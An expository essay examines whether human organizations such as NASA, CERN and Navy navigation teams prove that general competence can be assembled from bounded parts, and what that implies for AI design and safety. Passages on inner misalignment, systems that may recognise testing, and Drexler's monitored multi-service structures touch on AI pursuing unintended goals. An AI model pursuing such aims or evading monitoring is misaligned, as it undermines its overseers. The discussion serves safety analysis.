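# Human organizations as evidence that general competence can be assembled from bounded parts

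## The argument and the terms it depends on

A car manufacturer makes a product that none of its employees could make alone. Its gearbox engineers do not know how to mix the paint, and its steel buyers could not press a door. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, used car making as an example in a talk on 19 November 2025, which Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports. Under kaizen, the system of continuous improvement that Japan took up after the Second World War, factory workers received carefully chosen information about the wider production process and their own place in it. Teaching every line worker everything about the car was not feasible, so somebody had to guess which facts mattered most. Workers who had those facts became better at improving their own step.

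An organization is a group whose members have distinct roles, communicate, and produce a joint result. Firms, government agencies, armies and scientific communities are examples. Many of them do things that no member could do alone, and some do things that no member fully understands. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers treat this as evidence about machines. If people who each know a little can together build cars or run a space programme, then perhaps engineers can build a very capable AI system from many limited components, without needing to build one huge general mind.

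### The argument in steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Some organizations achieve what none of their members could achieve alone.
2. Every member is a bounded part: limited in what he or she sees, knows, may do, has time for, or is able to think.
3. Organizations can have general competence, which is the ability to achieve many different goals, including goals that nobody foresaw at the founding.
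4. Structure is what turns bounded members into a competent whole. Somebody splits a problem into subproblems, members solve these apart, and somebody recombines the results.
5. AI components can fill the roles that people fill.
6. Therefore engineers can assemble general competence from bounded AI components, and no single component has to possess it.

Few people dispute that organizations outdo their members in some sense. The claim that AI components can fill people's roles is about machines, so studying firms cannot settle it. Much of the difficulty with the argument comes from the word "bounded", which covers two very different conditions.

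A member with a limited view lacks information, time, skill or authority, but may still be generally intelligent. The steel buyer, for example, could design gearboxes after some years of training, and if the steel market collapsed she would work out something sensible to do. A part with a limited mind has limited intelligence, so it can do only a narrow kind of task and cannot cope with a new one. A simple welding robot in the same factory has a limited mind, and it will go through its welding motions even if the car body fails to arrive. Both the buyer and the robot are bounded parts, but an argument that treats them alike will go wrong.

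### Why AI researchers care

Many of today's most capable AI systems rest on a learned core, a single trained model that holds the system's general ability. Developers build this model by adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters until its outputs score well. They do not write its goals or plans into it, and they cannot easily inspect it to find out what it has learned.

This leaves room for inner misalignment, in which a trained system ends up with goals other than the ones its developers trained it for. Suppose they train a program on maze puzzles whose exit is always on the right. The program may learn to seek the exit, or it may learn to go right. Both score perfectly in training, and the difference appears only when somebody moves the exit. Such a mismatch is a nuisance in a maze, but it could do serious harm before anyone noticed in a system with broad abilities that can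 make long plans and perhaps recognise when people are testing it.

The argument from organizations appeals for reasons beyond engineering convenience. If general ability can come from the way parts fit together, no single part needs all of it, and a part that only checks budgets has little ability to pursue an aim of its own. People could also inspect what the parts send each other without seeing inside them, much as an auditor reads a firm's memos.

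### Drexler's version

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the argument at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), while he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He objected to picturing advanced AI as one rational agent with a goal of its own. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead, a growing pool of systems that each perform some task, including developing new services.

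Drexler begins Section 38 of his report, on how broadly capable systems coordinate narrower ones, with human organizations. He calls it a truism that organizations achieve things beyond individual competence, and he attributes this to differentiation. They employ people who do different tasks with different knowledge, as in the pin making Adam Smith described or in any modern corporation.

He then argues that this arrangement is more than a workaround for small human brains. Knowledge comes in blocks that depend little on one another, so one person can learn organic chemistry while another learns financial management, without either waiting for the other. Day-to-day work clusters in the same way, and whoever coordinates a chemical plant needs only a fraction of the knowledge that the chemists and accountants need. In his view, merging these tasks would bring little benefit even to a mind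 without human bandwidth limits. Putting the whole job inside a black box would only reproduce the same division of tasks where outsiders can't see it.

This is the strongest part of his case because it gives a reason why the human example would carry over to machines. If the division of labour follows from the structure of tasks, it should reappear whoever or whatever does the work. But a reason for dividing the work does not by itself show how narrow each worker can be.

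The section's machine evidence is a neural translation system from 2017. One component acted as a manager, passing fragments of sentences to a few "experts" chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts were small networks that all began with the same design. During training they came to specialise in particular aspects of grammar and meaning, though nobody had assigned them specialities. The design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. However, a single training process shaped all the experts inside one model, which remained as hard to interpret as any other, and the system could only translate. So although the experts resemble limited minds that add up to something better, and the case is good evidence that specialisation helps, it is weak evidence that separately built parts can add up to general competence.

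Section 39 of the report argues that specialised services can add up to general intelligence. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers a region of it. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles marks a service that nobody has built yet. A task that lands in a gap goes to a backstop of services that develop other services, which are slower and cost more to use the first time. General intelligence, he reasons, is the capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of capabilities. An integrated, extensible set of services has that capacity, so it is general AI even though it is not one agent. Drexler (2018) put the point more briefly in a talk the year before, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he said that the C of "comprehensive" plays the role of the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

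On this picture, generality depends on the services that develop new services, because ordinary services handle only the tasks that somebody foresaw. Drexler thinks that these development services can also consist of parts, since research and development is a collection of relatively narrow technical tasks. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubted this in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report. He pointed out that some problems, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, come with hardly any past examples. People facing such a problem fall back on common sense, which they presumably have because they know a bit about thousands of subjects, from gardening to ballistics. As Alexander reports it, Drexler's answer is that reasoning across many domains would still be "a service", and that a system able to do it need not be an agent. That may be right, but it gives up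 the claim that every part is a limited mind, since a component that reasons across every domain is not one, even if its role in the whole is tightly restricted.

Drexler seems comfortable with this. His favourite example of a safe service is a translation system that knows a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology but only turns one text into another. He bounds the task and allows the component to be knowledgeable and opaque. When he later recast the idea as "open agencies", in which separate systems propose, criticise and carry out plans, he warned that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that large and arbitrarily capable models could in principle fill every role. His argument, read closely, requires the parts to have bounded roles but allows them to be broadly competent, so readers who cite him for the view that narrow AI is enough are claiming more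 than he did.

The idea has since spread. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that humanity's first contact with powerful AI would come through many interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. Drexler has also restated the argument with a larger example than pins. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, he observes that spacecraft reach the Moon even though nobody understands the whole mission and no unified agent controls it. People outside AI safety use similar language. Weyl told his audience that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in corporations, democracies and religions, though he concluded that engineers should stop separating AI systems from the people around them.

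### What an existence proof can establish

Human organizations serve here as an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because an instance of it exists. Birds were once an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight. This kind of argument is hard to attack because one instance is enough. A single organization that does what none of its members could do alone shows that such a thing is possible, however many firms go bankrupt and however many armies blunder.

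A successful firm shows that general competence can be assembled from bounded parts, but not how often such arrangements work, how much they cost to run, or whether they are safe. Similarly, inventors who watched birds knew that flight was possible, but not what engine they would need or how many pilots would die. The gap between possibility and practice is already visible with AI. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a formal model in which no worker has both of two needed skills, yet a well-sorted team reaches a combined ability, "mosaic intelligence", strictly above that of any member working alone. It also reports that OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems find productive coordination difficult, because agents that train together readily settle into working independently and never learn to divide the labour.

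An existence proof also applies to other cases only to the extent that they resemble the original one. The members of every firm, army and scientific community are human beings, most of whom can hold a conversation, learn a new trade and notice when an instruction makes no sense. These organizations prove that general competence can be assembled from parts with abilities like these, but extending the result to simpler parts requires further evidence.

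### Three conclusions and a safety claim

Several different conclusions travel under the name of this argument. They rise in strength, and each needs evidence of its own.

| Claim | Content | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Group claim | A group can do what no member can | A joint result that the best member could not match alone |
| Limited-view claim | Members with limited views are enough for general competence | Groups of general thinkers, each with partial information, skill and authority, that succeed at varied and unforeseen goals |
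| Limited-mind claim | Members with limited minds are enough for general competence | A system that copes with new tasks although each of its parts fails outside one narrow task |
| Safety claim | The assembled whole has no dangerous goals | A record of what the whole actually pursues, including aims that nobody gave it |

Establishing the limited-mind claim would nearly establish the limited-view claim too, since it is harder to assemble general competence from parts that lack general intelligence than from parts that lack only information. The limited-view claim does not establish the limited-mind claim. A thousand brilliant people who each see one page of a plan may accomplish a great deal, but their success would not show whether a thousand simple programs could do the same. Whether human employees have limited minds or only limited views is a factual question, and one can test it by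 asking what they do when the routine breaks down.

The most common mistake in judging the argument is to treat good evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. For example, a Moon landing supports the group claim and probably the limited-view claim, but some people conclude from it that a collection of narrow AI tools would have general ability. Critics make the reverse mistake when they observe that employees are intelligent people and conclude that organizations provide no evidence for any of the claims.

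Two recent papers on AI show how much the argument depends on the choice of parts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers how AI of roughly human generality might lead to artificial superintelligence. One route is the coordination of many such systems, by analogy with general human intelligence aggregating into "superintelligent social and organizational entities". The paper attributes the advantage of human organizations mainly to parallel work, which gets round the limits of any one individual, and to specialisation. The analogy fits well because the parts are general intelligences in both cases. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general ability emerges from a network of agents with complementary skills, some of them general-purpose assistants and others highly specific automated workflows. The more general the agents are, the more support human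 firms give this hypothesis, and they give it almost none if the network consists entirely of narrow workflows.

Unlike the other three claims, which concern what a system can do, the safety claim concerns what the system will aim at. Drexler supports it partly with a formal argument that a set of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent with a single scale of preferences. For example, three people who each rank three plans consistently can still vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A. He also makes a practical argument, set out in AI Prospects. In a well-designed structure, some systems propose plans, rival systems criticise them, others monitor the results, and people make the choices, so the reliability of the whole does not depend on trusting any one component.

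These considerations show that an assembled system can avoid turning into a single agent with dangerous aims, but not that it will, as Drexler acknowledges. He finds no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he lists unintended agent-like behaviour among coupled services as a problem needing further study. He also remarks that societies and organizations may themselves drift toward instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or ensuring survival, which help with almost any other aim. Human organizations are thus an awkward precedent for the safety claim, even if they support the claims about ability. When an audience member at the 2018 talk asked whether Facebook and Google could get alignment right, Drexler replied that he worried less about organizations making aligned AI than about "whether the organizations themselves are aligned with general goals".

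## Is the achievement the group's, and is it general?

Two checks help decide how much of the argument a given organization supports. An organization passes the time check if no single member could have produced the result alone in a whole working life. If someone could have, the organization did little more than save time. An organization passes the new-goal check if it can take up goals that nobody designed it for. One that does a single thing very well may still fail this check, in which case it lacks general competence.

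### A pin workshop and a Moon programme

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a small workshop he had seen where ten men divided up the roughly eighteen operations of pin making, such as drawing the wire, straightening it, sharpening the point and fixing the head. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone could barely make one pin a day and certainly could not make twenty.

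Even at twenty pins a day, such a man would need 2,400 working days, or about eight years, to match one day of the workshop's output, and more than two thousand years to match a year of it. The workshop therefore passes the time check, but only on volume. Practice, special tools and fewer changes of task make the ten men faster at producing something that one man can make alone.

The pin workshop fails the new-goal check. If customers wanted buttons instead of pins, the eighteen operations would be useless, and the existing division of labour would not determine what the man who straightens wire should do next. The owner could buy other tools and retrain the men, but he would then be designing a second workshop with the same people. Pin making, which Drexler cites as an example of differentiation, is good evidence that specialisation raises output, but it is no evidence of general competence.

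NASA's Apollo programme passes the time check more convincingly. By NASA's count, about 400,000 people worked on it at its peak, in more than 20,000 firms and universities. One year of work at that level equals about 10,000 forty-year careers. Even with unlimited time, a lone engineer could not have done it all, because some jobs had to be done at the same time. During a landing, two astronauts worked on the surface while a third kept the command module in orbit and controllers in Houston monitored the spacecraft's systems.

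Apollo's staff could also cope with the unexpected. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon. Engineers had designed the lunar module to support two men for 45 hours, and now it had to keep three men alive for about 90. People on the ground worked out how to ration its power, and how the crew could fit the command module's square air filters to the lunar module's round openings with cardboard, plastic bags and tape. This was impressive, but the goal was not new, since bringing crews home had always been part of the job.

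NASA passes the new-goal check, at least across a fair range of engineering. It turned a Saturn rocket stage into the Skylab space station, which it launched in 1973. After the oil crisis its Lewis Research Center in Ohio ran a federal programme to develop large wind turbines, the first of which began turning in 1975. Nobody had wind power in mind when Congress founded the agency in 1958. The credit belongs to the agency more than to Apollo, which ended in 1972 after achieving its single goal. Whether an organization passes often depends, as here, on where one draws its boundary.

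### Fixing a ship's position

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, studied a much smaller military organization in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). He observed the navigation team on a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*, and recorded how its members worked out the ship's position near land.

A bearing taker on each side of the bridge points a telescopic sight at a landmark, such as a lighthouse, and reads off its compass direction. Neither bearing taker can see the chart. A recorder inside the pilothouse calls out when to take each reading, hears the numbers over a telephone line and writes them in a log. Next to him, a plotter draws a line on the chart through each landmark in the reported direction. The ship must be somewhere on that line. Lines from three landmarks cross to form a small triangle, called the fix. If the triangle is large, somebody has made an error,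 but the team can't tell from the triangle who made it. The team repeats the cycle every few minutes.

In open water one quartermaster does all of this alone, so no step is beyond a single trained sailor. Near land he would be too slow. A ship moving at ten knots covers about 300 metres a minute, so if he walked across the bridge between readings, he would be taking them from different places. The team therefore passes the time check in a harbour but not on the open sea. The example is useful mainly for showing how a group can produce a result that most of its members never see, but it is a poor example of a result that no individual could understand.

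Hutchins was also present when the ship's gyrocompass broke down during the approach to harbour. The sailors had to use the magnetic compass and make several corrections to each bearing to allow for its known errors. Over several dozen bearings, they settled into a new way of dividing the arithmetic that none of them had planned. However much of this came from the team's structure rather than the sailors' own intelligence, the team had found a new way to do the same task, fixing the ship's position, and nobody asked it to do a different one.

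Larger military units can take on a wider range of goals than a navigation team, so they do better on the new-goal check. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, the US Navy used helicopters from the USS *Bataan*, a ship built for landing Marines on hostile shores, to rescue residents of New Orleans.

### Two results from science

In 2015 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson in *Physical Review Letters*. The teams, ATLAS and CMS, each run their own detector. Their paper has 5,154 authors, and the list of names and institutions fills 24 of its 33 pages. They put the mass at 125.09 gigaelectronvolts, with an uncertainty of 0.24. ATLAS had reached an uncertainty of 0.41 and CMS about 0.30, so combining their data gave a more precise result than either team had reached alone.

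The author count overstates how many people did the calculation, because both collaborations list every member who has earned authorship through work on the detector, its software or its data. But it's a fair count of the people whose work the result depended on. A lone physicist could not have matched them even with unlimited time, because thousands of components had to work at once while the beams collided, and specialists in magnets, electronics, computing and statistics had to keep them working.

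ATLAS and CMS also do well on the new-goal check, but only within their subject, and nobody expects them to cure a disease or run a railway. Physicists designed the detectors in the 1990s as general-purpose instruments, with the Higgs boson as a chief target, and each collaboration has since published more than a thousand papers. In 2023 ATLAS reported quantum entanglement in pairs of top quarks, which theorists had proposed looking for only a few years earlier.

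The classification of the finite simple groups is a stranger case, because the product is a proof and the organization had hardly any formal structure. In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries that can be performed one after another. Simple groups are the ones that do not break down into smaller groups, just as prime numbers do not break down into smaller factors. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved it, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in some 500 articles totalling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, the informal coordinator, laid out a programme in the early 1970s, and people chose the parts that suited them.

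One mathematician could read the whole proof in about seven years, at five pages a day, but probably could not have found it alone. In the 1980s Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a shorter, cleaner proof, with the answer already known. Gorenstein died in 1992, and Lyons and Solomon were still adding volumes in the 2020s, together with Inna Capdeboscq. So the classification probably passes the time check, though less clearly than the Moon landing does. It also shows that a group can be wrong about its own achievement. Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one large part existed only as an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages of work.

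The network that produced the proof had one goal and shrank once most members believed they had reached it, so by itself it fails the new-goal check. The mathematical community as a whole passes easily because its members choose new problems all the time, but no one directs that effort.

### Kodak and Fujifilm

These organizations had different purposes, so they can't show whether two organizations of the same kind can differ in generality. Kodak and Fujifilm are a fairer comparison. Both depended on photographic film, employed many chemists and engineers, and faced the same shock. World demand for colour film peaked around 2000, then fell by more than 90 per cent over the next ten years as digital cameras replaced it.

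In 2000 Fujifilm earned more than half of its profits from film. Under Shigetaka Komori, its chief executive, it closed film plants and looked for other uses for what its chemists knew. They knew how to make very thin, even layers, so the company sold protective films for liquid-crystal screens. They also knew about collagen, from which manufacturers make the gelatine in film, and about the antioxidants that stop photographs from fading, so in 2007 the company began selling skin cream. A year later it bought a drug company. Kodak, which had employed about 145,000 people in the late 1980s, filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012.

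Kodak seems to have seen digital photography coming, contrary to the popular explanation of its decline. One of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built a digital camera in 1975, and by 2005 Kodak was selling more digital cameras in the United States than any rival. It had also owned a drug company and a large chemicals business until 1994, when its managers gave up both to concentrate on imaging, shortly before the company needed a broader business.

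Comparing only two firms cannot separate generality from luck. Demand for flat screens happened to boom as film collapsed, which helped Fujifilm, and a different new market might have favoured Kodak. Still, the two firms had similar people with similar knowledge, and one found new goals while the other largely did not. This suggests that generality comes in degrees and depends partly on how an organization uses its members. A stronger conclusion would require comparing many groups on a common scale.

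### Measuring general ability in groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can use factor analysis to compress a person's many scores into one number, called general intelligence or *g*. Woolley and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups also have such a number in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*.

They ran two studies with 699 people. In the first, they randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. The groups brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text. Scores on the tasks had an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in scores, and the next factor for 18 per cent. Groups with a higher *c* also tended to do better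 when they played checkers against a computer at the end (a correlation of 0.52). Neither the average intelligence of a group's members nor the intelligence of its cleverest member predicted the checkers result to a statistically significant degree.

The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and *c* accounted for 44 per cent of the variance. This time the final test was an architectural design problem. Individual intelligence predicted success among 63 people who tackled it alone, but among the groups *c* predicted success and the members' average intelligence did not. Across both studies, *c* was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and in groups where nobody dominated the conversation.

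The figure of 43 per cent reflects only a modest correlation among the tasks. If *k* tasks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first factor's share of the total variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Five unrelated tasks would give 20 per cent, or slightly more by chance, and five tasks that correlate at 0.28 give 42 per cent. Still, 43 per cent is within the usual range for individual intelligence tests, which is 30 to 50 per cent.

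A more basic limit on *c* as evidence about organizations is that it measures whether the groups that beat others at one task also beat them at the next, not how wide a range of goals any group can achieve. If forty groups could all do every task but a different one did best each time, the factor would vanish. The groups were also tiny and mostly short-lived, and they had little of the settled division of roles that makes a firm or an agency an organization. If *c* is real, it is evidence that ability can belong to a group as a whole and carry over between tasks, but that evidence comes from groups far smaller and simpler than NASA.

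### The dispute over the factor

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson doubt that *c*, the proposed general factor in group performance, is real. Their 2017 paper, *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found generally weak support for it. Their main objection is that *c* explains little about how groups perform on many of the tasks. Figures that Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) collected in *g versus c* for the first study of 2010 illustrate this. The share of variance that *c* explains, found by squaring each task's correlation with the factor, is 53 per cent for the visual puzzles, 13 per cent for the moral judgements and 10 per cent for brainstorming, so *c* is not much of a guide to which groups will brainstorm well.

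Credé and Howardson also suspect that two statistical artifacts inflated the correlations. Some groups seem to have made little effort, and a group that does not try will score badly on everything, whatever its ability. The data were also grouped in clusters, and members of a cluster can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to ability. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argues that a team's effectiveness depends on various things, including leadership, communication and decision-making skill, and that no single general factor can predict it.

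In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the critics had misinterpreted the evidence about the weaker tasks and that the data did not support the critics' claim about effort. They agreed that researchers needed better measures.

A larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and *c* accounted for 44 per cent of the variance, almost the same as in 2010. How members worked together predicted a high *c* better than individual skill or the make-up of the group did. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) describes the collaboration process as about twice as important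 as individual skill.

All 22 studies came from the same circle of researchers, so the size of this dataset does not settle the matter. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that the analysis left out published work by others, most of which disagrees with it. The earlier review by Rowe and colleagues found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part.

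Bias is one possible reason, but there are more ordinary ones. About 80 per cent of the studies in that review were too small to detect the relevant effects reliably, and the independent teams often used different tasks. In one of the failures, groups communicated only by text. But a general factor should hold up across different tasks, so if the change of tasks explains the failures, that is itself evidence against the factor being general.

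The two sides also disagree about whether *c* is anything more than the members' own intelligence added together. Rowe and colleagues found that *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on a later task, against 0.06 for the members' average intelligence, but the 0.06 figure comes from only five samples. Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put the correlation with average intelligence at 0.28, about the same as the correlation for *c*. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, working independently of Woolley, reported that members' average intelligence accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, which would make a group's intelligence mostly a product of its members' own.

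The debate has recently shifted to how many factors there are. Rowe and colleagues tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors, roughly acquired knowledge and fresh reasoning, fitted the data better than one, although 29 groups are few for telling such models apart. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of earlier experiments in which a single factor appeared only for tasks with one correct answer, while planning, negotiation and creative work seemed to need several. This matters for organizations because their managers spend much of their time on problems without a correct answer.

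Woolley and her colleagues have also revised their position somewhat. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalyzed data from the same 22 studies and found that a hierarchical model with three factors, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning, fit best. The model did especially well for established groups that had had time to develop ways of thinking together. It is still unclear whether an independent team using its own tasks would find the same three factors.

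## How limited members are combined, and what combining costs

The small groups that Woolley and her colleagues studied mostly worked together for a few hours, but people in a firm or an army have to coordinate their work for years. Economists and organization theorists have described four main ways to do this. People can split a problem into parts that hardly affect one another, pass hard cases to somebody who knows more, infer other people's needs from prices, or follow routines that nobody could write down in full. Each method lets a member do without most of what the others know, but the organization loses some time, information and quality in fitting its members' work together. This loss is called coordination cost.

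### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer a call, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora assembles ten parts into a small unit that holds together by itself, then ten small units into a larger one, and ten larger units into the watch. When he answers a call, he loses only his work on the unit he was assembling.

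Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent at each part. Tempus finishes a watch he has begun only if 1,000 parts in a row go in without an interruption, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs only ten uninterrupted parts in a row, and the probability of that is 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

These probabilities do not yet give the time each man needs. Let E(n) be the average number of steps it takes to get n parts together when every interruption sends the maker back to the start. He must first get n − 1 parts together, which takes E(n − 1) steps, and then try one more. One time in a hundred that step fails and he has the whole job to do again. So

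E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + 0.01 × E(n)

and, starting from E(0) = 0, this works out as

E(n) = (0.99^−n − 1) / 0.01.

The formula gives about 10.6 steps for a unit of ten parts. Hora builds 111 such units for each watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), which takes about 1,170 steps. For 1,000 parts the formula gives about 2.3 million steps, so Tempus takes nearly 2,000 times as long. At one minute per step, Hora finishes a watch in under twenty hours, while Tempus needs more than four years of working day and night.

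Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. His shortcut counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, the average loss when a call spoils one, although nine attempts in ten run to the full ten parts. Correcting this doesn't affect his point, but the interruption rate matters a great deal. At one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus takes only about 50% longer than Hora. With no interruptions, Hora is slower, because joining units adds 110 steps. Building in units therefore saves time only when interruptions are frequent enough to make up for the extra steps.

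If each department in an organization finishes and checks its own part, a mistake, a resignation or a change of plan usually spoils only one department's work. Simon suggested, half playfully, that empires behave this way too. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the large pieces that he and his father had assembled, and these survived.

### Nearly separate parts

Hora's units work because each holds together regardless of the rest. Few real problems divide so completely, and Simon called systems whose parts affect one another weakly "nearly decomposable." He imagined a perfectly insulated building with good walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. Over a few hours, each room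 therefore behaves almost as though the others did not exist. Over several days, the rooms affect one another, but only through their average temperatures.

A department is like a room in this building. Its members deal with one another all day and with other departments occasionally, so they can work knowing only a summary of what happens elsewhere. On the bridge of the *Palau*, the plotter needed only one number from a bearing taker, not an account of how he had found the lighthouse.

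This gives some theoretical support to Drexler's claim that knowledge and work come in blocks. But Simon also noted that nearly decomposable systems are very rare among all the systems one could imagine. He argued that they are common in nature because systems with stable intermediate forms are the ones that have had time to evolve. Something similar probably holds for organizations. Successful firms mostly work on problems that split well, so we learn little from them about how many problems do not.

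### Passing hard cases upward

Splitting work by subject depends on people knowing which subject a problem belongs to, and often they don't. A customer with a dead machine, for example, may not know whether to ask for an electrician or a programmer. Garicano (2000) showed in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* that a hierarchy is a natural arrangement when it is hard to match a problem with the person who can solve it. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and they pass the ones they can't solve to specialised problem solvers, who learn the rarer or harder ones.

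A hypothetical repair firm illustrates the saving. Each technician meets one fault a day and can fix 80 per cent of them. A question takes up an hour of a supervisor's eight-hour day, so one supervisor can answer eight questions and support 40 technicians. The supervisor solves six of the eight and passes the other two to a chief engineer, who also spends an hour on each and can therefore serve four supervisors and their 160 technicians. Any one technician meets a fault that needs the chief engineer about once in twenty working days. Teaching all 160 to fix such faults would be wasteful when one person can learn to do it and work on them full time.

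A supervisor can support more technicians if they are better trained or if their questions take less time. If the technicians learn to fix 90 per cent of faults, one supervisor can support 80 of them. Cutting the time per question to half an hour also lets one supervisor support 80, with no extra training. Quicker communication therefore lets members get by with less knowledge of their own.

Members of a hierarchy may also end up knowing less because they belong to it. In the theory that Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) present in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, differences in knowledge are larger among people who work in such hierarchies than among people who work alone, and low-skill workers learn relatively less. If that is right, some of the limits that make organizations look like assemblies of bounded parts are produced by the organization, and are weak evidence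 of what its members could have learned. *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, a survey by the same two economists, calls the empirical literature on these models nascent, though supportive so far on the importance of organizational decisions.

Passing cases upward works only when people notice that a case is beyond them. A technician who confidently misdiagnoses a fault never asks for help, so the chief engineer never hears of it. The system also needs someone at the top who can handle cases that nobody below has seen. A hierarchy therefore reduces the number of people who need rare knowledge, but a few must still have it.

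### Prices

In a hierarchy, the whole problem is passed to someone with the knowledge to solve it. Prices require less communication because they summarize what people elsewhere know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the grounds that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine, surplus stock or a ship about to sail half empty. No planner ever has all of this knowledge, and the statistics planners collect combine things that differ in ways that matter locally. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide, but that they also need to know something of what is going on everywhere else.

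In Hayek's example, one source of tin fails. The few traders who know about it compete for what is left, and the price rises. A manufacturer who has never heard of the failure sees only that tin costs more, so he uses less of it or switches to a substitute. Higher demand raises the substitute's price too, and its users economise in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in roughly the right direction. Most of them never learn whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for tin, but the cause makes no difference to what they should do. Hayek compared them with an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

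A market is not an organization in the sense used here because it has no joint result to produce, although organizations buy from markets and some set internal prices for what one department supplies to another. It is still the clearest case of people with limited views doing together what none of them could work out alone. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same solution as a market, but he objected that no such mind exists. He also conceded that the market's adjustments are probably never perfect, and that prices work less well the more rigid they are.

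A price is enough for trading tin because tin is a standard product, and a buyer does not need to ask what kind it is or whether the seller understood the order. But prices are a poor guide to whether a legal opinion is sound.

### Routines

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter wrote about knowledge that people cannot put into a message. Their chapter *Skills* (1982) treats individual skill as the counterpart of an organization's routines. They define a skill as the ability to carry out a smooth sequence of coordinated behaviour that usually works in its normal setting. Much of the knowledge behind a skill is tacit, meaning that the person who has it cannot fully describe it. Swimmers stay afloat largely by keeping more air in their lungs than usual, though most do not know it. A student pilot can spend a few minutes memorising a paragraph on how to land and still be unable to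 do it.

Knowledge can be more or less tacit. Words convey algebra better than carpentry, and carpentry better than gymnastics. When enough depends on it, people can put a surprising amount into words. Nelson and Winter mention emergencies in which instructors on the radio have talked passengers with no flight training through landing a small plane.

Organizations have routines, such as the way a hospital ward hands over to the night shift. Each member knows a step and the signal that starts it, but there may be no one who knows the whole sequence. Nelson and Winter's phrase for this, as given in a summary of their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* on the academic wiki AcaWiki, is that firms "remember by doing". Members keep the knowledge by practising together. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how organizations form routines by drawing conclusions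 from their own history and the experience of others, and turning them into fixed ways of acting. Staff who join later can follow a routine without knowing the events that led to it.

An organization can also lose what it stores in this way. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons agency needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that its contractors had last made in 1989. Few written records of the process survived, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was not right. They eventually found that it had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which the new plant's cleaner methods removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered.

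Routines are the weakest of the four mechanisms when the goal is new, because a routine suits the circumstances in which people developed it. Nelson and Winter acknowledge that routine does not explain all organizational behavior. A firm with only routines would struggle to make a new product, as Smith's pin workshop would if its customers asked for buttons.

### A worked example of the best team size

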